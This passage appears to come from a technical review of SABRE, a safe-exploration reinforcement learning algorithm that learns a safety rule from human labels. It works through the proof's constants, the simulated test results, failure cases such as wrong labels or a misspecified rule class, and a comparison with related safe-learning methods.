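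A surviving candidate can be wrong only in doubtful states, so a bad one is wrong in more than $1/(4d_\theta)$ of them. For a threshold, that is more than one in eight. The proof shows that labelling a number of doubtful states proportional to $d_\theta^2\,(d_{\text{VC}}+\log(H/\delta))$ will very probably rule out every bad candidate. $d_\theta$ is squared because the proof relies on estimating every candidate's error rate to within about $1/d_\theta$. Ruling out any one bad candidate takes a number of labels proportional to $d_\theta$, so a sharper analysis could probably avoid the square.

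The batch needs enough episodes to encounter that many doubtful states. The proof leaves out steps where the chance of doubt is below $\Delta/8$, since together they add too little to matter. At the other steps, about $8k/\Delta$ episodes are enough to yield $k$ doubtful states on average, which is why $m$ grows as $H^3/\epsilon$. The batch either halves $G$, averaged over the episode, or leaves that average no higher than $\Delta/2$.

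**Enough batches remove the doubt for every permitted policy.** Let $\mu_{\max}$ be the largest doubt $G$ of any permitted policy. The doubts of the $d_\Pi$ covering policies then add up to at most $d_\Pi\,\mu_{\max}$. In each round the learner finds an exploration policy whose doubt is close to the maximum, and the batch removes at least half of that policy's doubt. The covering policies together visit the newly settled states at least as often as the exploration policy did, so their total doubt also falls.

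As long as the largest doubt stays above both $\Delta$ and half of $\mu_{\max}$, each round lowers the total by more than $\mu_{\max}/8$. This can't continue for $8d_\Pi$ rounds, because the total would drop below zero. So $8d_\Pi$ rounds halve the largest doubt or bring it down to $\Delta$, and

$$B\ \ge\ 8\,d_\Pi\left\lceil\log_2(1/\Delta)\right\rceil$$

rounds bring it down to $\Delta$ from any starting point.

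**After $H$ epochs, the result holds for every safe policy.** A safe policy $\pi^\star$ may use actions that SABRE doesn't yet permit, so let $\tilde\pi$ be its cautious copy, as in the proof of Lemma 1, based on the labels held at the start of epoch $n$. SABRE permits the copy throughout the epoch, so by the end its doubt is at most $\Delta$, and its chance of encountering a doubtful state during an episode is at most $H\Delta$.

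The copy behaves like $\pi^\star$ over the first $n-1$ steps unless it meets a state that was in doubt when the epoch began. Let $u_n$ be the largest chance that a safe policy meets doubt in its first $n$ steps, given the labels after epoch $n$. Then

$$u_n\le u_{n-1}+H\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad U(D)=u_H\le H^2\Delta=\frac{\epsilon}{4H}.$$

By Lemma 1, the remaining uncertainty reduces the reward by at most $H\,U(D)\le\epsilon/4$. The learner's final run adds at most $\epsilon/2$ to this loss, so the total loss stays below $\epsilon$.

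The appendices of both the published paper and the 2022 preprint mistakenly define the copy by the labels held at the end of the epoch. Such a copy may take actions that were still in doubt when the epoch began. If it does, it isn't permitted, and the limit of $\Delta$ doesn't apply to it. Using the labels from the start of the epoch fixes the argument without changing the theorem.

### Three classes of environment

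Bennett and colleagues apply the theorem to three kinds of environment for which suitable learners exist.

In a *tabular* problem, the agent can list all the states. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that such problems assume no structure across states, so the number of states has to be small.

In a *block* problem, the agent sees rich observations, such as images, that come from a small number $S$ of hidden states, and no two hidden states can produce the same observation. The learner here is HOMER, from *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019). As it explores, HOMER learns which observations belong together and builds a set of policies that reaches each hidden state with at least half the highest possible probability. It can then use these policies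 to optimise any reward.

A problem with *low non-negative rank* also has hidden states, but different hidden states may produce the same observation. If $d$ is the smallest number of hidden states that can describe the environment, then $T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{z=1}^{d}P(z\mid s,a)\,P(s'\mid z)$, where $T$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$. The learner for this class is Rep-UCB, from *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2021). It learns a compact description of the environment as it explores.

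The published bounds are as follows, without the powers of $\log(1/\delta)$:

| Environment | Limit on $d_\Pi$ | Learner | Episodes for one run of the learner | Total for SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | $S$ | UCB-VI | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ | $H^8S^2A\,d_\theta^2d_{\text{VC}}/\epsilon^2$ |
| Block | $S$ | HOMER | $H^4S^8A^4/\epsilon^2$ | $H^9S^9A^4\,d_\theta^2d_{\text{VC}}/\epsilon^2$ |
| Low non-negative rank | $d$ | Rep-UCB | $H^5d^4A^2/\epsilon^2$ | $H^{10}d^5A^2\,d_\theta^2d_{\text{VC}}/\epsilon^2$ |

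The totals are looser than the theorem because they multiply terms that the theorem adds. For a tabular problem, the theorem gives

$$\frac{H^8S^2A}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^4S\,d_\theta^2d_{\text{VC}}}{\epsilon}.$$

When $\epsilon$ is small, the learner's part dominates, and it doesn't depend on the safety class. If $d_\theta$ and $d_{\text{VC}}$ had the values for Hanneke's straight boundaries in ten dimensions, the extra factor in the table would be between 60 and 1,000.

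The tabular row could improve further, because it uses the regret bound for the simpler version of UCB-VI. Azar and colleagues proved a better bound for the other version, which would save a factor of $H$ once the number of episodes is large.

The block row, however, omits some factors that affect the number of episodes. In Misra and colleagues' theorem, that number also depends on the size of the function classes HOMER searches and on how hard the least accessible hidden state is to reach. If the best policy reaches that state with probability $\eta$, part of the bound grows as $1/\eta^3$. SABRE can make this worse, since blocking doubtful actions may leave only unlikely routes to some states.

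### What the constants come to

The appendix contains enough explicit constants to work out a budget, although Bennett and colleagues don't do so. Take $H=5$, $d_\Pi=21$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The horizon and the 21 match the paper's test environment, which has 21 hidden states. Then

$$\Delta=\frac{0.1}{4\cdot5^3}=0.0002,\qquad B\ge8\cdot21\cdot\lceil\log_2 5000\rceil=8\cdot21\cdot13=2{,}184.$$

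Five epochs make 10,920 batches, each of which may fail with probability at most $\delta_{\text{explore}}=0.05/(4\cdot10{,}920)\approx1.1\times10^{-6}$. To be generous to the algorithm, set $d_\theta=1$, which is lower than even a threshold allows, and drop the VC term. The proof then asks for

$$k\ge50\log\frac{2H}{\delta_{\text{explore}}}\approx800,\qquad m\ge\frac{8}{\Delta}\left(k+3\sqrt k\,\log\frac{2H}{\delta_{\text{explore}}}\right)\approx86\text{ million}.$$

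The batches alone therefore take about $9.4\times10^{11}$ episodes, or roughly a trillion. A simulator running a thousand episodes a second would need 30 years.

The learner's own episodes add to this total. In a tabular problem with 21 states and 4 actions, each of the 10,920 exploration runs needs $H^3SA/\epsilon^2 = 4.2\times10^{10}$ episodes at the required accuracy of 0.0005, before constants and logarithms. The label bound is far lower but still in the billions, partly because it is calculated for every batch as if nothing had been labelled before.

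These budgets are enough for the guarantee, but learning may need far fewer episodes. In the paper's experiment, SABRE came close to the best possible reward within 7,000 episodes. An intermediate line of the same proof gives a batch of about 40 million episodes instead of 86 million. Much of the remaining excess comes from planning for the worst case, in which the doubtful states turn up at some step in only one episode out of 40,000 and the robot still has to collect 800 of them.

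## How it did in tests, and when its assumptions fail

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on one simulated task, which they call a proof of concept. An episode lasts five steps, and the agent has four actions. The 21 hidden states lie along four paths. The high-reward path gives a reward of 0.2 per step and 2 at the end, so the best possible return is 2.8. The low-reward and unsafe paths each give −1 per step. The safe path gives 0, and the agent can't leave it. On the high-reward and low-reward paths, one action continues along the path, one crosses to the other, one is unsafe, and the fourth is the known safe action, which leads to the safe path.

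The agent receives a noisy, scrambled list of 16 numbers instead of the hidden state. It also receives a list of safety features for each action, and the true safety rule is a weighted sum of these features. All the features vary on the low-reward path, so the agent can learn a lot about the weights from a few labels there, whereas only one block of features varies at each step on the high-reward path. The task therefore favours an agent that first spends time on the low-reward path, as SABRE should.

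The black-box learner was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. SABRE ran for five epochs of one round each. In each round, PPO trained for 1,000 episodes, and the resulting policy ran for 100 more to collect states for labelling. After these 5,500 episodes, PPO optimised the real reward for 1,000 episodes, and the final policy ran for 500.

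In five replications, SABRE took no unsafe actions and ended close to the best return. PPO without a safety constraint reached a similar return but took many unsafe actions while learning. SABRE requested labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered. That is about 70 labels if each of the 35,000 steps counts as one pair, or 280 if each step counts as four pairs, one per action.

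The agent took no unsafe actions in the simulation, which shows that the code works but is little evidence of how safe it would be in real houses. The simulation was designed to meet the safety conditions, with the true rule in the class, correct labels supplied by a program, and a safe action always available. The agent was also given the right safety features, whereas a cleaning robot would have to extract them from camera images.

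The high return is more informative, because Theorem 2 doesn't cover this run. PPO has no proven limit on the number of episodes it needs, and the run used far fewer rounds and episodes than the theorem requires. Rewards also ranged from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, but adding 1 to every reward and dividing by 3 would fix this without changing which policy is best.

### The simple approach came close

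Bennett and colleagues also tested SABRE-RO, their version of the simple approach, which optimizes for the real reward from the start. It had labelling sessions as often as SABRE did, and they compared the two with two or five epochs and with 40 or 100 collecting episodes per batch.

With two epochs and batches of 100, SABRE needed around 70 labels to reach a return of 1.9, the fewest of any configuration. That return is 68 per cent of the optimum, although Bennett and colleagues describe it as half. SABRE also learned the safety rule accurately in fewer rounds of labelling. SABRE-RO avoided the negative rewards that SABRE collects while exploring, and Bennett and colleagues call SABRE-RO "almost as competitive".

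The small gap between SABRE and the greedy method is a weak result for SABRE, given that Bennett, Misra and Kallus designed the task to make greedy learning do badly. The design may explain the small gap. At each step of the high-reward path, the agent only needs to understand the features that vary at that step to continue, so a greedy agent can learn what it needs one step at a time without ever learning the whole rule. A task in which the high-reward path gave no information about its dangers would distinguish the two methods better.

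### When no candidate rule is right

Safety depends on the true rule being in the class and on the known safe policy actually being safe, which Bennett and colleagues call "a major limitation". Suppose the robot's designers thought only of stairs, so under every candidate rule, rolling forward is safe beyond some distance from the top step. The owner has labelled it safe at 40 centimetres and unsafe at 5. An electrical cord lies 80 centimetres from the stairs. Rolling forward there is safe under all the remaining candidates, so the robot runs over the cord.

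The owner gets no warning, because SABRE requests labels only where the candidate rules disagree. The labels it does request can't reveal the problem either, provided the agent checks for doubt exactly and updates after every label. When an action is in doubt, at least one candidate classifies it as safe and at least one as unsafe, so some candidate fits whichever label the owner gives. The agent therefore always has a rule that fits its data, even if every rule in the class is wrong. Labelling whole batches without updating, as in Algorithm 1, could reveal the problem by producing labels that no rule fits.

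One remedy is for the owner to judge a random sample of the actions that the candidates agree are safe, before the robot takes them. If 300 checks find no error, fewer than 1 in 100 such actions are unsafe, with 95 per cent confidence. This takes several times as many labels as SABRE may have used in the experiment, and it gives a probability instead of certainty. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses a similar idea for learning from recorded episodes. It scores behaviour using comparisons of which of two clips is safer, and reserves separate yes-or-no judgments for its safety certificate. Flipping some of the comparisons made the scores worse but never invalidated the certificate.

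Designers can also widen the class of candidates. Bennett and colleagues suggest learning the safety features $\hat\phi$ from data and allowing for an error $g$ in them, so that a candidate's score becomes $w^\top(\hat\phi(s,a)+g(s,a))$. A higher limit on the size of $g$ gives more protection but leaves the safety of more actions uncertain.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that even if an agent's set of models excludes the true one, the agent stays safe as long as its worst-case prediction is at least as pessimistic as the truth. SABRE can't rely on this, because it discards an overcautious candidate as soon as one label shows that it forbids something safe. If SABRE kept all such candidates, it would never eliminate a rule that forbids everything, and the robot would never move.

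Active learning also has results for classes that contain no perfect rule. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) proves a guarantee that holds when the best available rule's error is no larger than the target error. But the guarantee limits only the overall error, so a robot that classifies 99.9 per cent of images correctly can still fall down the stairs because it misclassified one.

### When a label is wrong

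One wrong label can permanently eliminate the true rule. Suppose rolling forward is safe only beyond 30 centimetres, but the owner mistakenly labels an image taken at 15 centimetres as safe. Every remaining candidate rule then classifies anything beyond 15 centimetres as safe, so the robot may roll forward at 20 and fall. SABRE will no longer request labels at 20 centimetres, so the owner can't correct the mistake.

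Wrongly calling an action unsafe near the stairs only makes the robot keep further away. With other classes of candidates, this mistake can be dangerous too. If every candidate has exactly one cord on the floor, a false alarm in one place makes the robot treat the rest of the floor as clear.

The paper's linear test can fail more dramatically. In the earlier example, the score for rolling forward was $w_1x+w_2$, with a "safe" label at 0.4 metres and an "unsafe" one at 0.05. Because of the flaw with zero weights, the test still requests a label at 0.02 metres, although the answer should already be clear. If the owner answers "safe" by mistake, the weights have to satisfy

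$$0.4w_1+w_2\ge0,\qquad 0.05w_1+w_2\le0,\qquad 0.02w_1+w_2\ge0,$$

and the only solution is $w_1=w_2=0$. The largest and smallest possible scores are then zero everywhere, which the test counts as safe, so the robot could roll forward even at the top step. An implementation should treat this case as a contradiction and use only the known safe policy until somebody has found the wrong label.

A labeller who is right 99 per cent of the time has only about an even chance of getting 70 labels all correct. Taking the majority of three independent answers for each label raises that chance to about 98 per cent, but it triples the work. It also doesn't help if the image is misleading, since all three people may then make the same mistake.

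### When no action is safe

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) object in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* that many dangerous settings have no known safe policy. They write that even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action in a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour one metre from a brick wall.

A defender of SABRE could reply that the mistake came earlier. A car at that speed needs about 40 metres to stop, so the labeller can call it unsafe to keep going with 45 metres left if the car would be too close to stop by the next step. If labels mark every action that leads to a state where no action can prevent a violation as unsafe, an agent that takes only safe actions never reaches such a state. The known safe policy, such as braking, then has to work only in the states the agent can reach.

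Under this reply, the labeller has the harder job of foreseeing the crash instead of just recognising danger. The state also has to include the car's speed, which a single photograph doesn't show. The safety class has to cover the more complicated rule, too. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a linear class would need the squared speed as a feature. If the road may be icy, safety is certain only if the labeller forbids every action that has even a small chance of leading to a position with no way out.

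If the known safe policy were unsafe in some states, the first sign could be an accident, because the code for the experiments never sends that policy's action for labelling. The designers could reduce this risk by having people label that action too, in a sample of the states the agent visits.

### What later methods assume instead

Wachi and colleagues' own algorithm, LoBiSaRL, replaces the known safe policy with a conservative one, such as driving at a low constant speed, that limits how much the state can change in one step. It also assumes that the safety features change smoothly from state to state. It uses these assumptions to calculate how far an action's safety score could fall by the end of the episode, and permits the action only if the score would still be high enough. For example, if the score can fall by 0.1 per step and ten steps remain, the agent needs a margin of 1.

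The conservative policy doesn't have to be safe everywhere, but the agent has to start far enough from danger, and longer episodes need a larger margin. LoBiSaRL receives a noisy yes-or-no signal after each action and keeps the whole episode safe with high probability. Longer episodes require each action to be safer. For a 99 per cent chance of completing 50 steps without an unsafe action, each action must be safe with a probability of about 0.9998.

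Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where a move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time. It took no unsafe actions and earned 76 per cent as much reward as an agent that ignored safety. A version that checked only the current action earned 86 per cent but took 3.3 unsafe actions on average. The comparison didn't include SABRE.

Other researchers also start from prior policies. *ActSafe* (2024) assumes an initial set of safe policies, which could come from a simulator or recorded data. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that can in effect "stop time" in any state. Their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of future cost and switches to a conservative policy before the sum exceeds a budget. The conservative policy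 may incur some cost, as long as it meets the budget when run from the start and incurs no more cost than the optimal policy would from any state. SOOPER has worked on real hardware, but it needs numeric costs, and it limits the expected total cost instead of forbidding each unsafe action.

Another way to reduce the labeller's work is to ask about whole episodes. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, show an evaluator an episode, or segments of one, between rounds of training. The evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if anything in it was unsafe. Their algorithm, RLSF, gives every state in the segment the same label and trains a classifier on these labels. The classifier can therefore count harmless states as unsafe. If a robot passes through a hallway in ten episodes and later falls down the stairs in seven of them, the classifier will count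 the hallway as unsafe. With enough data, it errs only on the cautious side, and shorter segments reduce the error.

RLSF needs fewer labels because it collects them only for episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states. It doesn't keep the agent safe during training, and trained agents still committed violations in the tests, at rates from about 0.01 per cent of steps in one task to 1.9 per cent in another. In the driving tasks, the untrained agent was so unsafe that nearly every longer segment would have been labelled unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues used labels for single states instead. A script supplied all the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that people would be less consistent.

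In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) do allow for people who judge inconsistently. They study how to train systems such as language models on human judgments without ever running an unsafe policy. Their method, ZO-LBPG, starts from a policy that meets every safety limit by some margin. It uses many yes-or-no judgments to estimate the remaining margin, then changes the policy in steps small enough not to cross a limit. With high probability, every policy it runs stays within the limits, but the limits apply to averages over whole episodes, so a single response can still be harmful.

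The number of judgments needed for the guarantee also grows as $\epsilon^{-8}+d^5\epsilon^{-7}$, where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the policy. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and only 100 parameters, that is about $10^{17}$ judgments, ignoring constant factors. SABRE's bound on the number of labels grows only with powers of $\log(1/\epsilon)$, largely because its labels are never wrong and one label can rule out many candidates at once.

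SABRE's agent can't ask for help in the middle of an episode. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can ask a mentor at any moment what the mentor would do. The agent assumes that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Even so, in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero over time.

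*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to earning reward in environments where the agent never gets a fresh start. SABRE needs fresh starts because it learns over many episodes. The extended guarantee can take effect very slowly, because its bound on total lost reward grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on average loss per step takes about four million times as many steps.

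| Method | What it needs in advance | Where safety information comes from | What it guarantees about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE | A class containing the true rule, and a policy safe in every state | Correct labels on single actions, between episodes | No unsafe action, with certainty |
| LoBiSaRL | A conservative policy, smooth features and a safe enough start | A noisy yes-or-no signal after each action | No unsafe action in an episode, with high probability |
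| SOOPER | A conservative policy and smooth dynamics | Numeric costs during the episode | Expected cost within a budget, with high probability |
| RLSF | A limit on total cost | Labels on episodes or segments, between rounds | None during training |
| ZO-LBPG | A starting policy within the limits | Noisy judgments of whole episodes | Averages within the limits, with high probability |
| Asking a mentor | A learnable class containing the mentor's policy | The mentor's own action, on request at any step | Risk approaches the mentor's over time |

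Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor. Their agent can either abstain, which is always safe but earns nothing, or act, which may do unlimited harm. It can't learn what acting would have done by abstaining, so it has to learn by acting in situations close to one where acting is already known to be beneficial. If every situation it meets is far from that one, no algorithm can reliably learn when to act. SABRE's agent can also hold back safely, but it can learn while doing so because the labeller can judge the action it didn't take.
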